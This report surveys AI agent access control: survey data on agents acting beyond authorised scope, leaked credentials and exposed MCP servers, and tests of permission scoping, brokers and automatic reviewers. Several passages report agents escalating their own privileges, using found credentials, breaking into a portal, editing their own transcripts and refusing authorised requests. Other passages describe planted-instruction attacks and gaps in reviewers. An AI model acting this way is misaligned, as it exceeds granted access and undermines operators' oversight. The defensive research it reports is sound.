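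Few companies say they can withdraw an agent's access quickly. In the EMA survey, 55% said that containing an agent would take hours and manual work. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers for the security company Trellix. The officers estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours on average and responding takes another eight. Those averages include incidents caused by employees. All of these figures are estimates, and an operator who has never tried to cut off an agent may misjudge how long it would take.

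In the Aembit survey, 49% of respondents said they contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, and 42% by shutting down the computing environment where it runs. Shutting down the environment leaves any copied credentials working.

### Why incident figures range from 47% to 98%

In the EMA survey's best-known result, 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. Other surveys produced very different incident figures. The highest comes from Economist Enterprise research supported by Rubrik, a data security company. According to AAP, 98% of the more than 800 respondents in that research, all of whom operate agents in live environments, had experienced a disruptive incident.

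| What respondents reported | Share | Sponsor or supporter |
|---|---|---|
| A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% | Rubrik |
| An insider incident in the past year linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% | Trellix |
| A known or suspected incident in two years caused by Microsoft 365 settings or excess access | 90% | Syskit |
| An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% | Illumio |
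| An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% | Cequence |
| An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% | Token Security |
| Agents exceeding their intended permissions | 53% | Zenity |
| A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% | Zenity |

Chance explains little of this spread. If EMA's 202 respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around its 65% would be about 58% to 72%. The surveys covered different people and different events. Syskit's 90% falls to 39% when only confirmed incidents are counted, and both figures could include incidents that involved no agent. Illumio's 76% includes cases where AI recommended something risky, even if no one followed the advice. In the same survey, 26% said an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have.

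EMA found that 29% of respondents had experienced a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% had caught the problem before any material harm. But TechInformed notes that the report did not break down the effects by type or severity, so an hour of disruption and the exposure of a customer database could both count. Pogorelec makes the same criticism of Trellix's 95%, which counts any linked incident. In the Trellix survey, careless or accidental actions by people accounted for 43% of insider incidents on average, deliberate abuse by people for 29%, and AI or other autonomous systems for 28%.

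About a third of EMA's respondents knew of no out-of-scope action, but some of their companies may have missed one, since 46% of the whole sample could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. The 65% figure may therefore be too low. People who have had trouble with agents may also be more willing to answer a survey about them, which would inflate the figure, and the answers can't be used to work out which error is larger.

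Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes. A sponsor can influence which questions are asked and how the results are publicized, even if the answers are accurate. In the Zenity survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said agents never did so. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who did not answer "never" as having a routine problem.

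Cequence's press release makes a similar mistake. It states that 31% of agent pilot projects "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned", and that many left working credentials behind. According to TechInformed, respondents were asked what had happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents, and it cannot be used to calculate the share of all pilots that ended this way.

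Some results are easier to believe because they run against the sponsor's interests. Illumio sells network segmentation, but only 27% of its respondents said that advanced AI had made segmentation more important.

### Permissions that go unused

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining systems directly. The paper by Parkinson and colleagues includes two striking measurements of excess permissions, but neither concerns AI agents.

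Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities in cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they had. Microsoft publicised the figure in a post about new features of its own identity-security products. The figure covers cloud accounts in general and predates the wide use of agents. It also counts all permissions equally, though one heavily used permission to delete databases may be far more dangerous than the hundreds of harmless, unused permissions that a broad role can include. Some unused permissions may also be there for emergencies.

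In *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, presented at USENIX Security in 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues reported that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A workflow is a set of automated jobs that GitHub runs, for example to test each change to a program. These jobs usually follow a fixed script, so researchers can compare the permissions the jobs have with the permissions their steps require.

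Much of the excess probably comes from people not changing a default setting. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it examined did not declare any permissions, in which case, according to the study, GitHub gives the workflow write access by default. *Granite* (2025) counts a job as over-privileged if one of its steps has a permission that only another step needs. A job can be over-privileged by this strict standard without being especially dangerous, so even a figure near 100% is a poor measure of the size of the risk.

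The workflow figures still matter to an operator whose agent can write to a repository, because the agent may be able to change what the workflows run. But they don't measure how much of their own access agents leave unused. In a worked example from Parkinson and colleagues, a person connects a coding agent to GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository the person can access. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, but it needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. The unused share would change from task to task, though, since the agent's next task might be to repair code.

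### Agent servers open to the internet

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for these servers using two search engines for internet-connected devices, then contacted each candidate to check that it was live. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233, or about 41%, let anyone use their tools without logging in.

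Most of those open servers may be harmless. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company's customer-records system. Its owner had intended it for internal use, but a single request from outside was enough to show that others could reach it. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

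Servers that require a login can also have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The tested servers were probably weaker than average, because strict company access controls prevented the team from testing another 316.

The security researcher Padilla tested 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). A server without OAuth may still restrict access by requiring a fixed key. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers did not use OAuth, but 29% of all servers surveyed used a fixed token or key. The difference between the two studies' OAuth figures probably comes from how each found its servers. Padilla confirmed only 640 servers, while the scanning company Censys had counted more than 21,000 by May.

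Padilla also found 687 tools that could run shell commands with no access controls. Of 464 servers confirmed in one round of tests, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later, so a list of such servers goes out of date within days. Padilla attributes the disappearances to developers who deploy quickly without a security review, although short-lived demonstrations would produce the same pattern.

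These scans can identify an open server, but not which agents use it or who runs those agents. They also miss servers inside private networks, where many companies are likely to keep their most important tools.

### Leaked keys and how long they work

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.6 million new secrets, such as keys and passwords, in changes to public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells tools that find such leaks. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) criticises the company's 2024 figure for reasons that also apply to this one. The count depends on what the detectors recognise and how they treat duplicates, and finding a key does not show that it worked or that anyone misused it.

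Searches can find far more apparent keys than working ones. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found about 2 million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services, but only 1,748 worked. Most of the false matches came from one loose pattern for GitHub tokens, but even for OpenAI, only 181 of the 1,037 apparent keys worked. GitGuardian uses different detectors, so these proportions don't apply directly to its count of 28.6 million.

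Only a small part of this evidence concerns agents:

- GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, of which 2,117 worked, according to Ganesan. That is about 9%.
- *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that matched the patterns of API keys in posts by 101 agents. Some may not have been real keys.
- GitGuardian also counted 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services, 81% more than in the previous year. Such a key lets its holder use an AI service, and the person who leaked it may never have run an agent.

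GitGuardian also has data on what an agent with a shell might find. In late 2025 attackers used a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2 to collect credentials from programmers' computers and machines that build and test software. Of the nearly 7,000 compromised machines that GitGuardian analysed, 44% held more than ten secrets and about 5% held more than 100. An agent on one of these machines could have reached far more than its issued access. But the sample includes only compromised machines, and GitGuardian doesn't report how many ran agents.

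Leaked keys often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. Demir and colleagues found that working keys had been on public websites for 12 months on average. After the researchers warned the owners, about half of the keys disappeared from the websites within two weeks, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had apparently taken a key off their website without revoking it. About six months after the first warnings, 660 still worked.

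Demir and colleagues also measured what some of the keys could reach. The 119 working GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token reached 3,496 repositories, while others reached none. An operator who knew only that an agent had a GitHub token would therefore know almost nothing about the possible damage.

One of those tokens belonged to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters used in drones and toys. The developer told the researchers that the token could only read public repositories, but after checking, acknowledged that it had full access and revoked it. Surveys rarely reveal such errors, because nobody checks a respondent's answer against the system that accepts the credential.

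### From excess access to harm

The surveys and measurements agree on several points. In the Aembit survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need, which is consistent with the figures for cloud accounts and GitHub workflows. Only a fifth of Token Security's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and GitGuardian and Demir and colleagues both found credentials that still worked long after someone should have revoked them. In nearly every survey, managers were more confident than their checks justified, and the firmware developer made the same mistake with a single token.

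The agreement between surveys and measurements is more persuasive than any one percentage because the two have different weaknesses. For example, a vendor's choice of questions can skew a survey but cannot affect whether GitHub accepts a token. However, the most rigorous measurements cover ordinary accounts and keys, while most figures on agents come from questionnaires. Companies are therefore probably giving agents excess access much as they have long given it to people and programs, but whether they do so more often for agents is still uncertain.

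There is even less evidence about how much harm results. In the Token Security survey, respondents reported data exposure, disruption and financial losses from incidents with agents, but the published results don't include the size of the losses or show whether better knowledge of the agents' access would have prevented them. The scans found open servers and working keys but didn't identify anyone who may have used them. The firmware developer reviewed the code's history after revoking the token and found no sign of tampering. To estimate the harm from not knowing what an agent can access, researchers would need to compare losses at companies that check with losses at similar companies that don't, and none of these studies did so.

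## Tests of ways to limit an agent's access

Operators can remove an agent's excess access, but this may also stop useful work, because a task may need a permission that nobody foresaw. In 2026 several researchers tested ways to narrow access and measured how much legitimate work each one blocked. Others instead tested letting the agent keep broad access and relying on the model's training and on automatic review.

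### Four ways to narrow access

Suppose a customer's $40 lamp arrives broken, and a shop's support agent has to refund it. The agent has tools for reading orders, sending email, changing prices and making refunds.

The shop can start by hiding the tools this task doesn't need. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to identify the tools a task requires, notes that most systems grant access once per session and describe every connected tool to the model. The shop's program could instead describe only the order and refund tools. It could also reject calls to any other tool, because models sometimes call tools that haven't been described to them.

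The refund tool still permits a refund of any size to anyone, so the shop can restrict the call's arguments, the details the model fills in. Its program might accept only this order number, the card used to pay for it, and an amount up to $40.

The program can also replace the standing key to the payment service with a credential for this task alone that covers one order and expires after ten minutes. Some services already offer something similar. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour and cover only chosen repositories and permissions. An agent's needs can also change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that changes one file and then briefly needs a second. A system called PORTICO gives the agent access to the second file for that stage and removes it afterwards, whereas an ordinary sandbox might leave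 the file open for the whole run.

Finally, the shop can keep the credential in a separate service, often called a broker. The agent sends the broker a refund request. The broker checks the request against the shop's rules, attaches the credential, calls the payment service and returns the result. The agent never holds the credential, so a stranger who takes control of the agent can't copy it. The stranger can still request any refund the broker allows, so a broker that doesn't check the request's arguments is another confused deputy.

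The broker also has to run where the agent can't alter it. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that processing could also tamper with the rules.

### Deciding what a task needs

All of these methods need a person or a system to decide what the task requires. *PRISM* treats this as an empirical question and defines a tool as necessary to the extent that removing it lowers the agent's chance of finishing the task.

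A task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and found this for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data. The figure for Google was 3.2%. The minimal sets for a given task always authorised different operations, so an operator who follows least privilege exactly may still have to choose which risk to accept.

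Models don't reliably judge what access an agent needs. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, asked models which files an agent should be able to read, change or run for 120 shell tasks. According to Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need.

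An alternative is to decide an agent's access again at every step. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first works out what each tool does from its code and records of its use. While the agent runs, the system offers it only the tools the current step needs and checks its calls. They tested the system on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, and report that it substantially reduced successful attacks while task performance stayed high.

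### An evaluation on 600 office tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) measured how much access task-based scoping removes and how often it removes too much. The test used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading the database or emailing outsiders. A language model wrote 600 task descriptions and labeled each with the permissions the task needed.

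Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The employee's department may use it.
- A small language model, trained on 500 of the descriptions, predicts that the task needs it.
- It doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading the database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows that department to do both.

The small model reads the task description before the agent starts, so text the agent reads later can't influence the model. Noyan tested the system on the remaining 100 tasks and scored each permission from 1 to 3 points by risk. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of these points, and adding the small model raised this to 84.4%. Blocking forbidden combinations of permissions removed no further points, because none of them got past the earlier checks.

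The 84.4% is hard to interpret on its own, since a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The points that remained are more informative. The average task kept about 4.9 points, only about half a point of which was for permissions it didn't need. But 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they did need. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 16% to 32%.

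Noyan decided beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and that average precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) should be at least 90%. No setting met both conditions. At one setting, replacing the small model with Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the share of tasks that lost a needed permission to 11%, but left about 1.1 points of unneeded permissions per task. Noyan thinks finer permissions would help more than a better model. One permission, to read the database, accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk because it covers both harmless and sensitive records.

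The evaluation did not measure how many attacks the system stops, because all 600 task descriptions were legitimate and no agent carried out the tasks. Noyan warns that an attacker who can alter the task description could make the small model grant too much. If an attacker bypassed that model entirely, the rules forbidding certain combinations of permissions would remove no risk points in three departments and only 11.5% to 13.6% in the other three. In those other three, the rules would also block 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks would never use both forbidden permissions, so the system could allow most of them by applying the rule only when an agent tries to use both. Noyan has not yet tested that version.

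### Authorising one payment instead of all payments

An OAuth scope can permit an agent to make transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose PAuth, a system that authorises only the calls a particular task implies.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance to Citi from their Chase account. Both banks receive the signed text of the task. Each uses a language model to translate the text into a short program, then uses the program to derive the call it should expect. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $400 with a signed record showing where the figure came from. The agent passes this record to Chase, which checks the signature and calculates a quarter of $400. Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone else. This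 final comparison doesn't use a language model, so the agent can't change the result with persuasive text.

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench (separate from Yan and colleagues' test of coding agents, which has the same name) from AgentDojo's tasks and some new ones. It contains 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that deviate from them by changing a recipient or amount, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It also let all 100 tasks run without further questions, provided their descriptions were complete.

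With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 ran without the agent asking the user a question. One of the others was a request to add a colleague to "the necessary channels", with no channels named. Asking the user is reasonable here, but people often write this way, so 71% is probably closer to what an operator would see.

The perfect score against deviating calls is also limited evidence, because the researchers wrote those calls themselves and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the translation. PAuth depends on the user reviewing every task carefully and each service translating it correctly. Translation is cheap, at $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each service, but banks and other services would have to adopt PAuth before an operator could use it.

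### A budget for borrowed access

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more flexible scheme called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small amount of access and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires, and holding borrowed access uses up a budget that slowly refills. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything the agent has borrowed.

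The cost per minute is s × Σ(h × w), where the sum covers all the permissions the agent has borrowed. In the paper's example, w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The factor s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination of permissions that the agent already has, so s rises as the agent gets closer to the full combination.

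The forbidden combination in the example is untrusted input, private data and a way to change or send things outside. An agent that reads public comments has one of the three, so φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. Borrowing read access to public code therefore uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access to that code adds a second element, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

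Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget was too small for another. It held each for 11 to 18 minutes, and an agent can copy a file in seconds. When it tried to publish, the issuer refused because a fixed rule bans combining access to private code with permission to publish. That ban prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could read.

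The simulation illustrates the rules but doesn't test them, because nobody has built the system yet. Setting the prices would take judgement. When Parkinson and colleagues labeled tools as reading, writing or administering for their separate experiment, an independent rater agreed with 82% of the labels in a sample of 150. Unless the owner made an exception, the ban would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository after reading public comments.

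### Can an agent misuse a credential it doesn't have?

Noyan claims that a credential withheld from an agent "cannot be misused regardless of the agent's reasoning or evasion sophistication". This is true if the agent can't reach a copy and no other program will use the credential on its behalf. Withholding credentials then has an important advantage over safeguards that have to recognize bad behavior, because a more capable agent may learn to disguise what it does but still can't deduce a long random key.

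An operator, however, usually wants to protect the system behind the credential. Withholding the credential protects that system only if the agent can't find the credential elsewhere or get in without it. An operator might remove a database key from an agent's settings while a copy remains in a file the agent can open from its shell. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found in a public dataset. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal didn't need a credential at all. A more capable agent is likely to find more such routes, so its capability still matters when a credential is withheld.

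Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal's guarantees hold only if every action the agent can take goes through the service that issues credentials. They call this their most demanding assumption. Tokens stored inside tools and other people's leaked keys both violate it.

### The case for broad access

People who favor broad access can argue that agents are useful because nobody has to plan every step for them. If a system withholds something that 23% of tasks need, an operator has to handle those requests and, when busy, may end up granting everything. A bank clerk or a programmer has far more access than any one task requires, and employers rely partly on training, rules and supervision to prevent misuse. The same arrangement might be safe enough for agents if the model is well trained and a second model reviews its actions.

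Narrow limits may provoke the behavior they are meant to prevent. OpenAI found that during training, agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do this. It searched the machine, discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to give itself the same rights and changed the time. Models also tend to choose more powerful tools after an error, which suggests the same effect.

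*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the policies' effects on performance and cost varied by model.

There is also evidence that training can reduce an agent's use of excess access without making it less useful. Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks, rewarding it for finishing and penalizing it for using more access than a task needed. On 500 other tasks, the share of runs it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share in which it used excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

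These results came from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the chosen model completed 97.63% of runs safely, while the other two models reached about 86%. The improvement didn't carry over well to unfamiliar tasks. On ToolPrivBench, the model chose over-privileged tools in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. More training on similar tasks lowered this to 38.05%, and adding an explicit instruction lowered it to 26.65%. Tu and Tu conclude that training is a useful addition to permission checks and sandboxes but can't replace them.

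OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face breach support relying on safeguards around the model. The company measured how often agents compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym. Using the instructions and surrounding program from Codex, its commercial coding agent, could cut that rate to less than 1% of the rate with OpenAI's usual research instructions. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the breach and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

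OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and has not published the number of runs or the baseline rate. If half the baseline runs had led to a compromise, 1% of that rate would still be one run in 200, and about 1,200 agents used the message board in July. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the surrounding program together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The reviewer only judged actions that had already happened, so the agents had no chance to look for another way after a refusal. No outside group has repeated either experiment.

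Relying on a model's judgement doesn't eliminate wrongful refusals either. *SudoBench* (2026) gave ten models pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. With no information about who had authorised what, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. With that information, they carried out both in only 13.6% of pairs, but still carried out neither in 34% to 37%. They sometimes refused an authorised request because it involved sensitive data, such as personnel records. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro both refused more than 90% of unauthorised requests and completed more than 70% of authorised ones.

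### Automatic review needs to know the limits

Several coding agents now use a second model to approve or block actions without asking the user. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The 128 main tasks were jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files, and an answer key defined which objects the agent could change.

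The reviewing models approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond those limits. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that the models hadn't been told, because the rules appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of the agent's tools. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't mention that colleagues' files were off limits.

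The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits unstated | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits unstated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

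Codex's usual reviewer approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions and a stronger reviewing model approved 82, so using a stronger model was not a substitute for this sentence.

Stating the limits also helped the agents themselves. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. A limit therefore doesn't always reduce useful work, because an agent can also learn from a clear one what the user wants. However, the researchers took these sentences from the answer key. Operators would have to write their own, and nobody has tested what happens when those are incomplete or wrong. The study also didn't test attackers who adapt to the reviewer.

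Some errors remained because the reviewer couldn't see what an action would affect. A command to cancel job 4821, for example, doesn't show whose job it is. In tests that followed a common procedure and stated the limits, reviewing models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they saw only the commands, and 4% when they could also read the results of earlier tool calls. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read those results.

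Codex's reviewer made a different kind of mistake. In one round with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as having little authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. This may explain why OpenAI's results look so much better, because an attack on another company is easy to identify as dangerous, while deleting a colleague's files looks like routine maintenance.

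Estimates for a single product also vary widely. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% of 52 selected cases in which an agent had been overeager, and an outside test in which it missed 81%. In the outside test, 36.8% of actions never reached the reviewer.

### What 93% approval implies

Anthropic built this reviewer after finding that people approved about 93% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't show how careful they were. Users refused about 7% of requests, which could have included every bad request if 5% were bad, but if 10% were bad, users must have approved at least three in ten of the bad ones. To measure how well user approval works as a safeguard, researchers would need to know which requests users should have refused.

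There are other reasons to doubt that people can check every action. In PAuth's benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls, and 26 needed at least five. To approve each call properly, a user would have to verify account numbers and calculated amounts that they never specified. Sharma and colleagues argue that people respond by switching on automatic approval.

Approval is probably more useful when requests are rare and easy to understand. In the simulated attack on private code, the agent is supposed to be summarizing public comments when the owner receives a single request covering 22 private repositories, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the issuing service write the explanation from its own records, because a planted instruction could control what the agent tells the owner. They propose user studies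 to test whether such requests lead to better decisions.

### Comparing the approaches

The studies counted different things, so the percentages in the next table can't be used to rank the approaches. The table does show the drawbacks of each approach and where evidence is missing.

| Approach | Harm prevented | Work wrongly blocked | Burden on people | Reliance on the agent's good behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
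| Permissions for each task (Noyan) | 84.4% of weighted permissions removed; no attacks tested | 23% of tasks lost a needed permission | Handling requests for missing permissions | None for credentials out of reach |
| Checks on arguments (Sharma and colleagues) | All 634 deviating calls stopped | None of 100 complete tasks; 29 of 100 original tasks needed a question | Reviewing each task | Low |
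| Automatic review, limits stated (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) | 74–92% of out-of-scope actions blocked | 2–3% of authorised actions | Writing the limits | Low, but relies on a second model |
| Human approval | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | High | Low, but relies on people's attention |
| Training (Tu and Tu) | Excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of runs | Task success rose | Low for the operator | High |
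| Production instructions (OpenAI) | Compromises could fall below 1% of baseline | Unreported | Low | High |

Limiting access and improving behavior reduce different parts of the risk. The invented company with eight reachable systems had an expected loss of $20,000 a month, from a 1% chance of losing $2 million. If better instructions cut that chance by a factor of 100, the expected loss falls to $200. Limiting the agent to four systems worth $20,000 in total, with the chance still at 1%, also reduces it to $200, and doing both reduces it to $2.

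The expected loss is $200 in both cases, but with better instructions alone, one bad month can still cost $2 million. Narrower access caps the cost of a single incident at $20,000, provided that the operator has found every route to the other systems. Even if the tighter limits led the agent to try more workarounds and doubled the chance of an incident, the expected loss would be only $400, as long as those workarounds stayed within the four systems.

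The argument for broad access is therefore strongest for permissions that the agent often needs and whose misuse the operator could easily undo. It is much weaker for access the agent never needs, such as the ability to reset payroll's passwords.

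## How an operator judges whether an agent is still under control

After limiting an agent's access, an operator still needs to know whether the limits hold and what to do if the agent breaks one. An agent is under control if its operator knows what the agent can access and what it has done, and can revoke its access at any time. The operator can't do any of this without a list of the agent's credentials.

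### Building an access inventory

An access inventory needs a row for each credential, not just for each agent, because operators revoke credentials one at a time. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* summarises the advice of Roy Katmor, whose company, Orchid, sells software for managing such accounts. Katmor suggests recording an agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority (what they let it do in practice) and its behavior while running. Behavior changes all the time and belongs in the logs, but the rest fits in a table. The invented company, whose agent has four issued systems and can reach eight, might start with this:

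| Credential | What it permits | Owner | Expires | What else it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail token | Read and send in one mailbox | Head of support | Renews itself indefinitely | Password resets for payroll and the domain registrar |
| Billing key | Read invoices | Finance manager | 31 March | Nothing |
| Build-machine login | Shell as an ordinary user | Lead developer | Never | The file with the database key |
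| Repository token | Write to one repository | Lead developer | In 90 days | Automatic deployment to the production servers |
| Database key (found, not issued) | Read and change customer records | Nobody | Never | Nothing |

The permissions listed should come from the issuing service, because a credential may allow more than its purpose suggests, as PocketOS discovered. Each row should also say where copies of the credential are, which other programs use it, how to revoke it and when somebody last tested that. It should identify the credential by a label and omit the secret itself, because a file of every working key would be an especially valuable target.

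Recording a credential's purpose can expose excess access before it does any harm. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a ticket containing a planted request for another customer's details and includes those details in its reply. The agent's token covered the whole customer table because somebody had created it from an existing role during a two-week pilot and nobody narrowed it afterwards. If the token's recorded purpose had been "look up the customer who opened the ticket", a reviewer could have seen that the permission was far too broad. Borah, who works for the security company Akto, also advises naming an owner when the credential is created, so that nobody has to work out who is responsible during an incident.

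### Finding credentials nobody listed

An inventory that people write from memory will mostly contain issued access. To find the rest, the operator has to search several places:

- Services usually list their active keys, tokens, service accounts and connected applications, often with the date of last use.
- Files the agent can read may contain keys. These include configuration files, command histories, logs and old versions of code. Scanning programs recognise common key formats, though many of their matches will not work.
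- The agent's mailbox may hold welcome messages and password resets, which reveal accounts that somebody could recover through it.
- Network records show which services the agent's machine has contacted, including any that the inventory lacks.

An operator cannot verify everything an agent can access by checking only the company's central login system. Orchid reported that two-thirds of non-human accounts were created inside individual applications, where standard identity tools cannot reach them, according to SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026). Orchid sells a product to address this, so its figure may not be typical. But a payroll administrator, for example, can easily add an account for a program within the payroll software without recording it in the central system.

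An operator can also use two separate searches to estimate roughly how many credentials both missed. Suppose a search of the services finds 12 credentials, a search of the files finds 10, and 8 appear in both. The services search found 8 of the 10 credentials that the file search found, so it seems to catch about 80% of them all. If 12 is 80% of the total, there are about 15 credentials. The two searches found 14 between them, so they missed about one.

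Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that a credential missed by one search is no more likely than any other credential to be missed by the second. But both searches could easily miss a key that the agent created at an outside service, so the operator should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Reconciling the list and keeping it current

The operator reconciles the inventory by comparing it with each issuing system's records. If a credential is in the inventory but the service no longer lists it, it has probably expired, and a test request can confirm this. If the service accepts a credential missing from the inventory, somebody must promptly take responsibility for it or revoke it.

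The operator then compares the inventory with records of use. If a database log shows connections from the agent's machine and the inventory doesn't list that database, the agent has found a route that nobody recorded. This comparison is only reliable if the agent can't edit the log, and some of OpenAI's agents have altered their own transcripts. The Australian Signals Directorate advises running agents without write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. One way to protect the log is to copy each entry immediately to a separate machine on which the agent has no account.

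An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as somebody finishes it. People connect new tools, paste keys into files and start helper agents, and an agent may create credentials itself. An entry can also become wrong even if the credential hasn't changed. For example, if a colleague directs another service's password resets to the agent's mailbox, the agent's mail token can now give access to that service too. Companies usually close a departing employee's accounts, but Borah points out that nobody does the same for an agent that is no longer needed.

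Small omissions add up between reviews. If a company creates five credentials a week and its staff forget to record one in ten, the inventory will be missing six or seven of them by the end of a 13-week quarter. Borah doubts that quarterly reviews can work in companies where non-human accounts outnumber people by more than 50 to 1.

As a stronger safeguard, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry. An unrecorded key then fails the first time somebody uses it, which gives whoever needed it a reason to record it. This works only for systems that check the registry. The domain registrar, for example, will accept any valid login, even one that isn't in the company's registry.

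### Five questions

An operator with an inventory can ask five questions about an agent. The evidence for each answer has to come from outside the agent, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer to any of the questions.

| Question | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator list every live credential? | Current lists from the issuing systems match the inventory, and searches find nothing new | The agent's own account, or last quarter's list |
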